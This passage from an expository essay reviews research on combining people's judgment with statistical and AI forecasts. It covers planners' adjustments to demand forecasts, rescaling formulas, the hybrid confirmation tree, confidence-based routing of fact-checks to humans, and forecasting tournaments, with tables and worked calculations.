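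Training also can't use news that arrives after it ends. Le and colleagues designed their editing method for knowledge that becomes relevant only when someone needs the forecast, such as the 600-unit limit at the planner's warehouse. In TimeHF's formulas, the model's only input is past sales, so two products with the same history get the same forecast even if only one is in that warehouse. Including the limit in the training pairs could make forecasts worse, because the pairs would show that the lower forecast was better but not why. The model might then forecast too low for similar products in warehouses with plenty of room.

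## Letting demand planners change the model's numbers

Planners at companies that hold stock can already act quickly on late news, such as a warehouse limit, by typing a new number over the model's. In most supply chains, a simple statistical method makes the first forecasts, and planners then change the ones they don't believe, often in a meeting with colleagues from sales, marketing and production. To do this well, they must judge whether a forecast is wrong, in which direction, and by how much. Company records suggest that much of the trouble comes from misjudging how much.

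### Four companies

*Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009) compared more than 60,000 forecasts from four supply-chain companies with actual sales. In three of the companies, the planners' changes improved accuracy on average. Larger changes tended to help more, while small ones often hurt. Upward changes were much less likely to help than downward ones.

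The detailed figures below come from an earlier version of the study, *Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2006), which covers 66,068 forecasts for 1,536 products. Three of the four companies made medicines, food and household products. They forecast monthly, and their planners changed between 61% and 92% of the forecasts. The fourth was a retailer that forecast weekly, where planners changed 14% of the forecasts in one product group and 8% in another. The retailer's four forecasters had more than 26,000 forecasts to make each week, according to *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting* (Fildes and Goodwin, 2007). The pharmaceutical company held 17 review meetings a month, which took about 80 hours of staff time.

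The table covers only the forecasts that planners changed. Errors are percentages of actual sales, and the means leave out the most extreme values.

| Forecasts changed | Mean error, model | Mean error, planners | Median error, model | Median error, planners |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Manufacturers, upward | 29.1% | 39.6% | 20.2% | 17.6% |
| Manufacturers, downward | 46.9% | 26.6% | 20.7% | 15.7% |
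| Retailer, upward | 32.1% | 64.9% | 21.2% | 43.2% |
| Retailer, downward | 40.9% | 28.5% | 25.0% | 20.9% |

The manufacturers' changes reduced the mean error by 3.6 percentage points overall. Only the downward changes reduced it, and the upward ones cancelled much of that gain. Fildes and Goodwin write that banning upward changes would have raised the improvement to over 20 points, but that seems to be the average for the downward changes alone. Averaged over all 7,405 forecasts that the manufacturers' planners changed, the gain would have been about nine points.

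The mean percentages also exaggerate the difference between the two directions. A forecast of 100 units has an error of 100% if sales are 50, but a forecast of 50 has an error of 50% if sales are 100. Raising a forecast therefore risks a much larger percentage error than lowering it. *Measuring forecasting accuracy* (Davydenko and Fildes, 2013) shows that many common error measures are unsuitable for evaluating adjustments to demand forecasts. By the median, the manufacturers' upward changes helped a little, though less than the downward ones, so a small number of very bad increases must account for much of the damage to the mean.

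The retailer's results are partly due to a misunderstanding. Its forecasters often entered the amount of stock they wanted to hold instead of the sales they expected. If the model forecast 500 units, they might enter 550 so that the shops would rarely run out, and the researchers would then count the extra 50 as forecast error.

The models in this study were also easy to beat. The companies had not tuned them, and at the retailer, repeating the previous week's sales was more accurate on average than either the model or the planners. Some of the planners' changes may have corrected errors that better software would not have made.

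### Right direction, wrong size

A change in the right direction can still make a forecast worse if it is more than twice as large as it should have been. Fildes and colleagues counted how often each kind of mistake occurred.

| Forecasts changed | Right direction, too small | Right direction, too large | Wrong direction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Manufacturers, upward | 34% | 32% | 34% |
| Manufacturers, downward | 47% | 25% | 28% |
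| Retailer, upward | 17% | 32% | 51% |
| Retailer, downward | 46% | 33% | 21% |

The manufacturers' planners changed forecasts in the right direction 68% of the time. When they raised a forecast, the model's figure was typically 9.8% too low and theirs was 9.4% too high. These forecasts did typically need raising, but the planners raised them about twice as far as necessary. Their downward changes were closer to the right size and took the typical forecast from 14.0% too high to 2.2% too low.

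Larger changes were more often in the right direction. Among the manufacturers' upward changes, 74% of the larger half were in the right direction, compared with 55% of the smaller half. For downward changes the figures were 79% and 63%. Fildes and Goodwin's explanation is that large changes take some nerve, so planners make them only when they have a good reason.

More recent evidence is less favourable to planners. Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets (2024) pooled about 147,000 forecasts from six studies in *Forecast value added in demand planning*, whose title uses the industry's name for the improvement people make to a system's forecasts. Planners' changes typically improved accuracy and reduced bias for only just over half of the products, with some variation between datasets. That result alone can't justify the cost of a company's review meetings, because changes with no overall effect would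 also improve the forecasts for about half of the products. Upward changes were again more likely to do harm, and large downward ones were especially helpful.

### Why planners change good forecasts

Planners often have information that the model lacks. At three of the four companies, promotions were the most important reason for changing a forecast, and planners also mentioned prices, the weather and stock levels. Companies are unlikely to build statistical models of strikes or competitors' launches, so a person has to allow for them. Laboratory experiments suggest that changes based on such events usually help, provided that the information is reliable and random variation doesn't hide the effect. But in the pooled data, Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets found only weak evidence that planners made good use of information the algorithm lacked. The planners seemed to respond more to irrelevant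 or uninformative cues.

One such cue is random movement in the sales graph. People can explain almost any rise or fall after it has happened. Fildes and Goodwin imagine a forecaster who attributes a jump in sales to customers stocking up before a price increase. When told that customers hadn't stocked up before the previous year's increase, the forecaster switches to interest rates as the explanation. In a 1995 experiment by Joa Sang Lim and Marcus O'Connor, people kept making needless changes even when the screen showed that these were reducing accuracy and costing them money.

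Optimism probably explains much of the difference between upward and downward changes. Planners who estimate the effect of a promotion hear about it from the marketing staff who designed it. The researchers found little sign that planners had merely expected promotions to take effect too soon. If they had, two wrong-direction changes in a row should have been rare, because the extra sales would have arrived a month later. But 33% of the manufacturers' changes that followed a wrong-direction change were also in the wrong direction, which is about the usual rate.

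In an earlier study of product managers at a multinational company, 92% of forecasters thought office politics influenced their forecasts. Planners may make other changes mainly to show that they are working. A consultant told Fildes and Goodwin that review meetings tend to change more of the forecasts discussed early, before people get tired.

Planners also change forecasts in response to the last error, according to *Judgmental adjustments of computer-based forecasts* (Fildes and Goodwin, 2024). Reacting to recent sales can help, though. At the four companies, changes in the same direction as the latest movement in sales cut the median error by six points after a rise and 12 after a fall, while changes in the opposite direction made little difference. The researchers suspect that the event that prompted the planner's change had often already begun to affect sales.

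### Stated reasons, minimum sizes and rescaling

If planners make many changes without a good reason, an obvious remedy is to make them write the reason down. Fildes and colleagues expect that choosing a reason from a standard list would discourage small changes based on unreliable information, and would let a company learn which kinds of news its planners misread. This could not be tested at the four companies. Three had software with a place for notes, but planners used it so haphazardly that they couldn't explain their own past changes from the notes. In a separate survey of 149 forecasters, 69% said their companies recorded reasons.

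Another common piece of advice is to avoid small changes. OTexts' *Judgmental adjustments*, a textbook chapter, gives this advice and recommends adjusting only when the model lacks important information. Fildes and colleagues tested the advice about small changes by cancelling the smaller half of the changes in held-out data. The table compares the results with those of two other remedies, halving every change and rescaling each one by a formula.

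| Mean error in held-back data | Manufacturers, upward | Manufacturers, downward | Retailer, upward | Retailer, downward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model alone | 32.3% | 52.6% | 30.3% | 35.2% |
| Planners | 42.5% | 29.8% | 47.7% | 23.6% |
| Smaller half of changes cancelled | 45.1% | 36.0% | 47.3% | 27.0% |
| Every change halved | 38.1% | 49.3% | 38.5% | 27.8% |
| Changes rescaled by formula | 32.9% | 28.6% | 27.4% | 18.9% |

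Cancelling the smaller changes raised the mean error in three of the four groups and hardly affected it in the fourth, although the median error for upward changes fell from 21.7% to 20.0% at the manufacturers and from 41.8% to 35.6% at the retailer. Small downward changes were usually in the right direction, so cancelling them lost a small gain in accuracy. The worst errors came from large increases, which a minimum size doesn't prevent. The better argument for skipping small changes is that it saves time.

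Rescaling worked best. The researchers used past sales to fit a formula of this kind for each direction:

new forecast = a × model's forecast + b × planner's change

If planners made changes of exactly the right size, *b* would be 1. For the manufacturers, it was 0.99 for downward changes but only 0.45 for upward ones. Since *a* was close to 1, a company that follows the formula would accept nearly all of a planner's cut. But if the planner raised a forecast from 500 units to 600, the company would use about 539. For the retailer, *b* was 0.62 for downward changes and 0.27 for upward ones.

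Rescaling clearly beat the model alone in three groups. For the manufacturers' upward changes, its mean error was slightly higher than the model's, but its median error was lower (18.9% against 21.0%). Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets also report that correcting for planners' biases improved forecasts in their pooled data. Such corrections require a record of past changes and outcomes. Planners may also change their habits once they know their changes are being corrected, for example by asking for twice as much if they expect the formula to halve every increase.

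### Halving every change

A company without such a record could average the planner's forecast with the model's, following the 50-50 rule from Blattberg and Hoch's study of five companies. Their rule is for two independent forecasts, but demand planners have usually seen the model's forecast before they change it, so averaging just halves their change.

How much that helps depends on how far planners overshoot. Petropoulos, Fildes and Goodwin, in *Do ‘big losses’ in judgmental adjustments to statistical forecasts affect experts’ behaviour?*, measure a change against the one that was needed:

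change ratio = (planner's forecast − model's forecast) / (actual sales − model's forecast)

The change ratio is the planner's change divided by the change that would have made the forecast exactly right. A ratio of 1 is a perfect change, and a negative ratio means the planner moved the forecast in the wrong direction. The planner's error is |1 − change ratio| times the model's, so a change improves on the model if its ratio is between 0 and 2. Halving the change halves the ratio, so a halved change improves on the model if the original ratio was between 0 and 4. Suppose the model forecasts 500 units, the planner raises this to 750, and sales turn out to be 600. The ratio is 2.5, and the planner misses by 150 units where the model would have missed by 100. Halving the planner's change gives 625, the average of the two forecasts, which misses by 25.

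But halving makes a forecast worse than the planner's whenever the ratio is between 0 and 4/3, because it removes part of a change that was about right or too small. This is why halving reduced the mean error of the manufacturers' raised forecasts but undid most of the benefit of their lowered ones. A company that adopts the 50-50 rule should probably apply it only to increases.

### After a big loss

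Petropoulos, Fildes and Goodwin applied their ratio to 774 pharmaceutical products, with 25 months of data on each. The 18,192 changes they analysed were less successful than those in the four-company study. About 63% went in the right direction, but only 49% improved on the model, because many that went in the right direction were more than twice as large as they should have been. On average, the planners' error was 2.1% higher than the model's.

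A quarter of the changes were what the researchers call big losses, with a ratio below −1 or above 3. After a big loss, planners tended to make another large change, more often in the direction that had just failed. Someone who had forecast far too high, for example, was likely to raise the next forecast as well. The researchers had expected planners to overreact to the mistake by moving the next forecast towards the latest sales figure. They tested whether planners preferred to overstock, expected bad luck to even out or had misjudged the timing of an event, but the data supported none of these explanations. They concluded that planners were probably acting on unreliable information and sticking to it.

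In months that followed a big loss, planners' forecasts had errors 14% larger than the model's. The researchers calculated how several policies would have performed if a company had used them only in those months. A value below 1 in the table means a smaller error than the model's.

| Policy after a big loss | Relative error after a big loss | Relative error in all months |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Use the planner's forecast | 1.142 | 1.021 |
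| Advise against a change, if half comply | 1.077 | 1.006 |
| Ignore the planner's change | 1.000 | 0.989 |
| Average the two forecasts | 0.965 | 0.981 |

Averaging the planners' forecasts with the model's cut the error after a big loss by about 15% compared with the planners' forecasts, and by 3.5% compared with the model alone. So even the planners' changes after a big loss, the worst in the data, contained some useful information. Over all months, the averaged forecasts were 1.9% better than the model's, a small case of complementarity.

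The researchers found the problem and tested the solution on the same data, so the gain might be smaller for a new set of products. Their comparison also leaves out the simpler policy of averaging every month, so it is hard to say how much the focus on big losses adds. The row for advice depends on the assumption that half of planners would follow it. Lim and O'Connor's participants ignored the evidence on their screens, but Rianne Legerstee and Philip Hans Franses later found that experts' forecasts improved after explicit feedback on their performance.

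### Fitting a model to people's estimates

Rescaling corrects a consistent bias. Judgmental bootstrapping, the technique in Goldberg's study of clinical psychologists, removes inconsistency by fitting a formula to a person's estimates and using the formula's results in their place. Hardy, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Improving out-of-population prediction*, combined this with the use of an existing model. Their approach is meant for a business such as an ice-cream chain about to open its first shop abroad, which has a sales model for its shops at home but no foreign sales data with which to build another.

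In this method, the expert picks a familiar case that seems comparable, looks at the model's forecast for it, and then estimates the new case. After enough estimates, a program fits a new model to the expert's complete estimates, not to the adjustments alone.

Hardy and colleagues tested the method on 1,440 online workers in the United States, who estimated each month's average high temperature for three cities: one in the US, one elsewhere in the northern hemisphere and one in the southern hemisphere. Half worked alone. The others first chose one of 18 large American cities and saw a temperature curve for it. The program then fitted a smooth curve to each person's 12 estimates for each city. The last column of the table is calculated from the average reductions the paper reports.

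| City to estimate | Error working alone | Error with a US city's curve | Error with both the US curve and a fitted curve |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States | 14.5°F | 9.7°F | 9.8°F |
| Elsewhere in the northern hemisphere | 15.9°F | 12.5°F | 11.8°F |
| Southern hemisphere | 17.9°F | 15.9°F | 14.6°F |

Seeing the American curve helped most where it was most relevant. The fitted curve didn't improve estimates for American cities, but it helped most for southern cities, where people's estimates were worst. A simpler method, replacing each month's estimate with the average of the months on either side, worked about as well.

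These comparisons are with people working alone, which is the easier standard to beat. Hardy and colleagues also checked how accurate the forecasts would have been if participants had copied the curve of their chosen city without changing it. Copying would have been more accurate for American cities and would have made little difference for southern ones. The tenth of participants who did best on a weather quiz were an exception, because their changes made the forecasts for southern cities much more accurate, presumably because they knew that the seasons are reversed there. Their changes still made the forecasts for American cities slightly less accurate.

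The experiment used neither demand planners nor sales, and the method would probably help a company like the three manufacturers less. Smoothing a planner's estimates removes random errors but not consistent overforecasting, which a company with sales data can correct directly by rescaling the estimates. Smoothing could also flatten a real one-month jump from a promotion.

### Asking only for the direction

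The manufacturers' planners could often tell that a forecast was too low, but not how far to raise it. A company could therefore ask planners only to flag forecasts as too low or too high, and let a formula set the size of the change. Similarly, Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues write in *Introduction to the Special Issue on Judgment in Forecasting* that people can be very good at detecting abnormal departures from past patterns, because they know things the model doesn't, but that their adjustments are prone to many biases.

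A rough calculation shows what a direction might be worth. Suppose the model misses by 100 units on average, and the planner names the right direction 68% of the time, however large the miss. The change that minimises the expected squared error is then

(2 × 0.68 − 1) × 100 = 36 units

If the model's errors follow a normal distribution, moving every flagged forecast by 36 units cuts the mean squared error by about 8%. The best change would cut it by 23% if the planner were right about the direction 80% of the time, and by less than 1% if the planner were right 55% of the time. The best change here is only about a third of the typical miss because the planner is so often wrong about the direction. This may be part of what planners overlook when they choose the size themselves.

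None of these studies tests the idea directly, because people had to give numbers in all of them. Rescaling comes closest, but its formula still starts from the size of the planner's adjustment. A direct test would collect a number from some planners and only a direction from others, and compare both with the model alone. Such a test may already exist, since researchers are still developing new ways to adjust forecasts. For example, van der Staak and colleagues proposed a method in 2024 based on a case study.

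The size of a planner's change is still useful. Large changes were more often in the right direction than small ones, so a planner could at least say whether a forecast is slightly or badly wrong. The manufacturers' cuts were also about the right size on average and needed no correction. And suppose a planner who knows about the 600-unit warehouse limit could say only that a forecast of 1,000 is too high. A formula that lowered the forecast by a third of the usual miss would still leave it impossible.

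## Asking a person only when the model is disputed or unsure

A company can avoid the problem of size by asking a planner a yes-or-no question, such as whether Thursday's orders will exceed 600 units. The model can answer the same question, and the two answers will often agree. In *The hybrid confirmation tree*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) propose a way to combine the answers that requires a second person only when the planner and the model disagree.

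### How the tree works

In a hybrid confirmation tree, a person and a model answer independently. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person answers without seeing the model's answer, and this tie-breaker's answer is final.

Let h be the chance that a person is right and m the chance that the model is right, and suppose that all the answers are independent. The tree is right in three situations:

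- the first person and the model are both right, with probability hm;
- the model is wrong but both people are right, with probability h²(1 − m);
- the first person is wrong but the model and the tie-breaker are right, with probability (1 − h)mh.

Adding these up gives

accuracy of the tree = h² + 2hm − 2h²m

If people are right 70% of the time and the model 80%, the tree is right 82.6% of the time. It can beat the model, even though people are less accurate, because it changes the model's answer only when both people oppose it. In 100 cases, the two people would correct the model 9.8 times on average and overrule a right answer 7.2 times, a net gain of 2.6. In general, the tree beats the model if

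m < h² / (h² + (1 − h)²)

The right-hand side is the chance that two people who agree with each other are right. If each person is right 70% of the time, this chance is about 84%, so they can improve a model that is right less than about 84% of the time.

| People's accuracy | The tree helps if the model's accuracy is below | Tree's accuracy with an 80% model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 60% | 69% | 74.4% |
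| 70% | 84% | 82.6% |
| 80% | 94% | 89.6% |
| 90% | 99% | 95.4% |

It is easier for the tree to beat people. By the same formula, it is more accurate than one person whenever the model does better than a coin flip, and more accurate than a majority of three people whenever the model is more accurate than a person. It also takes less of people's time than a majority vote. In the example where a person is right 70% of the time and the model 80%, the tree needs 1.38 people per question on average, while a majority vote that stops once two people agree needs 2.42.

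A company with one very good planner could ask that person only to settle disputes. If a planner who is right 70% of the time answers first, and the tie-breaker is right 90% of the time, the tree is right 90.2% of the time. That is hardly better than asking the better planner every time, but the better planner answers only 38% of the questions.

### When people and models make the same mistakes

Real answers are rarely independent, because people read the same news and models learn from much of the same data. Berger and colleagues model this by having one answer copy another some of the time, while keeping everyone's overall accuracy the same. The table applies their formulas to people who are right 70% of the time and a model that is right 80% of the time.

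| Tie-breaker copies the first person | Model copies the first person | Tree's accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Never | Never | 82.6% |
| 20% of the time | Never | 80.1% |
| Never | 30% of the time | 80.1% |
| 20% of the time | 30% of the time | 78.1% |

A modest amount of either kind of copying removes nearly all of the gain, and the two together make the tree worse than the model alone. If the tie-breaker copies the first person, their agreement that the model is wrong is weaker evidence than it seems. If the first person tends to make the same errors as the model, they are less likely to object when it is wrong.

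### Six datasets, two of them forecasts

Berger and colleagues tested the tree on six existing datasets in which people and a model had answered the same questions. For each question, they ran the tree with every possible pair of people and averaged the results.

One of the two forecasting datasets comes from the Hybrid Forecasting Competition, which compared people, statistical models and combinations of the two on geopolitical questions. The dataset contains 1,055 forecasts by 111 people on 52 questions. They saw charts and news articles but no model forecasts. The model was the competition's most accurate combination of time-series methods.

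The other comes from ForecastBench (2025), a continuing test of how well people and language models forecast. It contains 21,302 forecasts by 500 people on 422 questions. The model was Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which led the benchmark in March 2025. The researchers call these questions geopolitical too, but many ForecastBench questions are about other things. According to Epoch AI, a program generates some of them from databases, including databases of economic statistics and share prices.

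| Task | Tree's gain over a majority of three people |
| --- | --- |
| Skin cancer, images taken with a dermoscope | 10.4 points |
| Skin cancer, other images | 8.5 points |
| Detecting deepfake videos | 7.9 points |
| Predicting whether a defendant will be rearrested | 2.3 points |
| Hybrid Forecasting Competition | 10.4 points |
| ForecastBench | 4.5 points |

The tree also needed 28% to 44% fewer human answers than the majority vote, and it beat majorities of 15 people. But the model alone was more accurate than the tree on all six datasets, including the rearrest data, where it was only slightly better than a person. On the Hybrid Forecasting Competition questions, the model must therefore have beaten the three-person majority by more than 10.4 points.

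This was a demanding test because the researchers used forecasting models that had already performed best. But it also favoured the tree. A model's probability counts as a yes only above some cutoff, and the main comparison used the cutoff that made the tree most accurate. Choosing the cutoff on separate cases gave similar results. An organisation that cared only about accuracy should have used the model alone. Berger and colleagues recommend the tree partly because at least one person approves every decision, as law or public trust may require.

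The competition data suggest that the tree fell short because people agreed with each other more than with the model. The typical Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.70 higher between two people than between a person and the model, probably partly because everyone saw the same charts and articles. If people who are right 70% of the time have a kappa of 0.7 with each other and make errors independently of the model, the tree can improve only a model that is right less than about 73% of the time, instead of 84%.

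Neither forecasting dataset tested domain experts. The competition's participants came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and ForecastBench's came from Facebook and Prolific, a site that recruits people for studies. Skill may matter a good deal. *In search for complementarity* (Berger, Andersen and colleagues, 2024), an earlier study on deepfakes, rearrests and skin tumours, found that a tree of high-performing people can beat both the algorithm and a human-only tree, because skilled people disagree with the algorithm on the right cases.

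ForecastBench's results also suggest that better tie-breakers might have helped. On 422 questions generated from databases, possibly the same ones, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a Brier score of 0.138. The public's median forecast scored worse, at 0.153, but the median forecast of superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records, scored better, at 0.118. Models have improved since then. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026) bases its conclusion on an extrapolation from superforecasts last collected in 2024. By the formula, superforecasters who are only as accurate as the model could still improve it as tie-breakers, provided their mistakes are independent of the model's.

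### Inside the disputes

A later paper, *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026), shows what tie-breakers do when a person and an AI model disagree. It compares the tree with the usual arrangement, in which a person sees the AI's answer and then decides. The comparison used ten datasets, with more than 41,000 human judgments, on tasks such as diagnosis and spotting false headlines. None of the datasets involved forecasting world events or sales.

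The tree was more accurate in all ten, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points. People who saw a correct AI answer that contradicted their own adopted it only 34% of the time. Tie-breakers, who didn't see the AI's answer, agreed with it in 71% of the disputes where it was right. Demand planners usually work the less accurate way, seeing the model's forecast before deciding whether to change it.

A rough calculation from these figures suggests that, on average, the tie-breakers added almost nothing to the AI's accuracy, although results varied across datasets. In 100 typical cases, the AI and the first person disagreed about 34 times, and the AI was right in 21 of those disputes. Tie-breakers backed it in about 15 of the 21. In the other 13, where the first person was right, they rejected the AI's answer only 47% of the time, or about six times. So they settled about 21 disputes correctly, the same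 number as someone who always sided with the AI.

If tie-breakers erred independently of the AI, they would be right equally often whether the AI was right or wrong. The difference between 71% and 47% suggests that cases that mislead the AI tend to mislead people too.

The tree can do badly when people know very little. In one of the ten tasks, spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 87% of the time and people 51%. If their errors are independent, then by the formula, the tree would be right only 69% of the time.

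### What a yes or no leaves out

To use the tree on forecasts, Berger and colleagues had to turn every probability into a yes or a no. They counted forecasts of 51% and 99% alike as a yes and assigned forecasts of exactly 50% to yes or no at random. This step can affect whether the tree beats the model.

Suppose an event happens in half of all cases, and a model always gives it a probability of either 80% or 20% and is right 80% of the time. The model's Brier score is 0.16. The tree in the earlier example is right more often, 82.6% of the time, but it answers only yes or no. If a user treats those answers as probabilities of 100% and 0%, the tree's Brier score is 0.174, which is worse than the model's.

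The company can fix this by recording how each answer came about.

| How the tree reached its answer | Share of cases | Chance that the answer is right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The first person agreed with the model | 62% | 90% |
| The tie-breaker sided with the model | 21% | 80% |
| The tie-breaker sided with the first person | 17% | 58% |

Using the chances in the last column as probabilities would lower the tree's Brier score to 0.129, well below the model's. When both people disagree with the model, their answer is only a little better than a coin flip, and a plain yes or no would hide that. The company would need past outcomes to estimate these chances, and shared errors would change them.

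A more direct solution is to keep everyone's confidence and let a formula combine it. Yáñez, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making*, did this with 171 neuroscience experts. Each expert saw three pairs of research abstracts, drawn from a set of 100. One abstract in each pair was real, and in the other a language model had changed the results. The experts picked the one they thought was real and stated their confidence. The formula was

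chance that version A is real = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + b × expert's confidence + c × model's confidence))

Confidence is negative if the expert or the model picked version B. The researchers estimated the weights a, b and c from the other 99 pairs, so a teammate whose confidence was a poor guide to the right answer would get little weight.

The three language models were slightly more accurate than the experts, but adding an expert improved all seven possible teams of models. This is close to the expertise at issue here, because the experts compared two possible results and never had to predict one from scratch. But the conditions were favourable, since the models dated from 2023 and the researchers deliberately used pairs on which the models were only slightly ahead, because a much better model leaves less for a person to add.

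### Sending people the cases the model is unsure about

The tree needs at least one person for every question. An organisation can save most of that work by asking people only when the model's confidence is low and using the model's answer alone otherwise.

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) tested this on fact-checking rather than forecasting. An AI system judged whether 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models were accurate. It produced up to 50 verdicts on each sentence and took the most common one. Its confidence was the share of verdicts that agreed. If that share was 62% or less, the majority verdict of several online workers replaced the AI's. The middle row of the table is calculated from the other two.

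| AI's confidence | Sentences | AI's accuracy | Accuracy of the human majority |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 62% or less | 280 | 60.5% | 71.3% |
| Above 62% | 1,638 | 92.4% | 82.2% |
| All sentences | 1,918 | 87.7% | 80.6% |

Individual workers were right 75.1% of the time. Although both they and their majority were less accurate than the AI overall, sending people the 280 low-confidence sentences raised accuracy from 87.7% to 89.3%. The gain follows from a simple formula:

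gain = share of cases sent to people × (people's accuracy on them − model's accuracy on them)

Here, people got 14.6% of the sentences and were 10.8 points more accurate on them, which gives 1.6 points.

This works only if the model's confidence is lower on the cases it is more likely to get wrong. If the AI's confidence had been meaningless, the 280 sentences would have been like any others, and people would have been about seven points less accurate on them than the AI. Accuracy would have fallen to about 86.7%. The confidence figures need good discrimination more than good calibration. If a model's confidence is always 20 points too high, the organisation can raise the cutoff by 20 points and send people the same cases.

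The cases that are hard for people must also differ from those that are hard for the AI. The AI's accuracy was 32 points lower on the low-confidence sentences than on the rest, but people's was only 11 points lower. If people's accuracy had fallen as much as the AI's, asking them would not have helped.

Jain and colleagues then gave workers help from the same AI system. Showing them its search results and quotations, but not its verdict, raised the combined accuracy to 91.3%. Some of that gain may have come from practice, because many of the workers could have taken part before. Workers who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts followed it too often when it was wrong. In a later round, more practised workers reached a combined accuracy of 90.3% without help. The search results and quotations no longer made a clear difference, and the fullest help, which included the AI's verdicts and confidence,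 made the workers less accurate.

### Being unsure about the future

Low confidence is a less useful reason to ask a person in forecasting than in fact-checking. A fact-checker can look up the answer to a question the model is unsure about, but a model may give an event a 50% chance because nobody can make a better forecast. Asking a planner about that event would waste the planner's time. Using low confidence to decide when to ask works best when the model is unsure because it lacks information the planner has, but the probability alone doesn't show whether that is the case.

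Disagreement between two models is another possible signal. If two models are equally accurate on yes-or-no questions, each is right in half of their disputes on average, so a person who is right in more than half would improve on either model. This holds even if the models share many errors, though they will then disagree less often. For example, if two models with independent errors are each right 80% of the time, and a person is right in 70% of their disputes, overall accuracy would be 86.4% and the person would answer only 32% of the questions. None of these studies tested that arrangement. A fair test would also compare it with averaging the two models' probabilities, which needs no person.

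Both signals would fail in the planner's warehouse example. Models that use only past sales could all predict with high confidence that shipments will exceed 600 units on Thursday, so nobody would ask the planner. With the confirmation tree, someone would ask the planner, but the answer would overrule the model only if the tie-breaker also knew about the limit.

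## Criticising and checking forecasts of world events

A yes-or-no vote leaves out the reason for it. If a planner can also write a sentence about the warehouse limit, colleagues can check that reason and use it again next week. People who forecast elections, epidemics and wars often write down their reasons and criticise each other's, but few studies have measured whether this makes the forecasts more accurate.

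### Grading the reasoning behind a forecast

*TFRBench* (Ahamed, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) presents a collection of written explanations for forecasts of sales, electricity use, taxi trips and other series. One AI program searches the web for relevant events, a second writes several explanations of what will happen next, and a third turns each explanation into numbers. A fourth ranks the results by MASE and by how well the numbers fit the explanation. If the best forecast doesn't beat a naive one, the fourth program writes a criticism and the second tries again, for up to three rounds.

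The benchmark's reference set includes just over half of the 9,819 samples. Three experts then rated 20 samples blind, giving the forecasts in retained samples an average of 3.88 and those in discarded samples 2.72.

The system had kept samples partly for their low error against the true outcome, so the experts' higher ratings went with greater accuracy. That is encouraging if the experts hadn't seen the outcomes. But the system also favoured samples whose explanations fitted their numbers, and the experts may have rated them highly for that. Judging whether a forecast beats a naive method is also much easier than choosing between two good forecasts.

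The explanations drew on information that no planner has. The program that criticised them could compare each forecast with what happened, and the search program looked for events from the forecast period. When Ahamed and colleagues gave the finished explanations to language models, the models' average accuracy rose from about 40% to 57%, but explanations produced using the outcome can reveal some of it to the models.

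They also found that models with better-rated reasoning made smaller errors. But a good model may simply write better explanations and better forecasts, so this comparison between models doesn't show that a reader can tell which of a single model's explanations to trust. That is probably hard, since the ratings of tournament forecasters' reasoning had almost no relation to accuracy.

### Five minutes with 114 health officials

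At a workshop in November 2024, Hoyt, Bergren and colleagues (2025, *Beyond Traditional Surveillance*) asked 114 public-health officials and disease modellers what share of Pennsylvania's flu cases in the coming season would be H3, a type that often causes worse symptoms, and how high hospital admissions would peak. The officials had five minutes for each question.

The H3 share was 40%, and admissions peaked at 4,318, far above the peaks of 200, 1,299 and 933 in the previous three seasons. Compared with a simple statistical model, the officials' combined forecast gave a much higher probability to the actual H3 share but a slightly lower probability to the actual peak.

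The officials differed most from the model on low values. The model gave a 21% chance of a peak below 200 admissions, while the officials gave 3%. For an H3 share below 20%, the model gave 38% and the officials 1%. The last column of the table shows the calculated result if the researchers had used only these doubts, cutting the model's probability for the low range to the officials' figure and scaling up its other probabilities.

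| What happened | Probability from officials | Probability from model | Model with its low range cut |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 40% of cases were H3 | 25% | 6% | 10% |
| Admissions peaked at 4,318 | 5% | 7% | 9% |

The corrected forecast beats the model's on both questions and the officials' on the second. One would hope for this result from people who can spot an implausible forecast. But there were only two questions, and both outcomes fell outside the ranges that the officials doubted. The H3 share had been 20% a year earlier, so a 1% chance of a lower figure looks overconfident.

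The officials also wrote 102 reasons for their forecasts of the peak. Some expected a severe season because the vaccine might match the virus poorly or fewer people were getting vaccinated. Others pointed out that recent peaks had been around 1,000, which was too low by a factor of four. Hoyt and colleagues used a program to sort the reasons into five themes, such as past seasons, COVID-19 and vaccination, but didn't test which themes went with accurate forecasts. They propose a national system to collect forecasts, reasons and outcomes, so that a language model could learn to tell effective from ineffective reasoning.

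### Four months of argument

The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament gave people much longer to criticise each other. The research group behind ForecastBench brought together 80 experts and 89 superforecasters to forecast threats such as nuclear war, pandemics and artificial intelligence, in some cases up to 2100. They worked first alone and then in teams, and the organisers rewarded persuasive arguments.

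After four months, neither group had changed the other's forecasts much. The median expert still gave human extinction by 2100 a 6% chance, and the median superforecaster gave it 1%. For extinction caused by AI, the figures were 3% and 0.38%.

The criticism may still have been useful. People shouldn't change their forecasts in response to weak arguments, and nobody can say yet which group should have changed its forecasts, because most of the outcomes won't be known for decades. But if two forecasts of the same event differ by a factor of six, at least one of them is badly wrong, and months of written criticism did not reveal which.

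### People who work with a model

Teams of people and programs have a clearer record, because their questions resolve sooner. In the Hybrid Forecasting Competition, run by the US intelligence services' research agency, 1,085 people used a system called SAGE to forecast 398 world events over eight months. Some saw a statistical model's forecast as well as past data. SAGE then combined the human and model forecasts, giving more weight to recent forecasts and to skilled forecasters.

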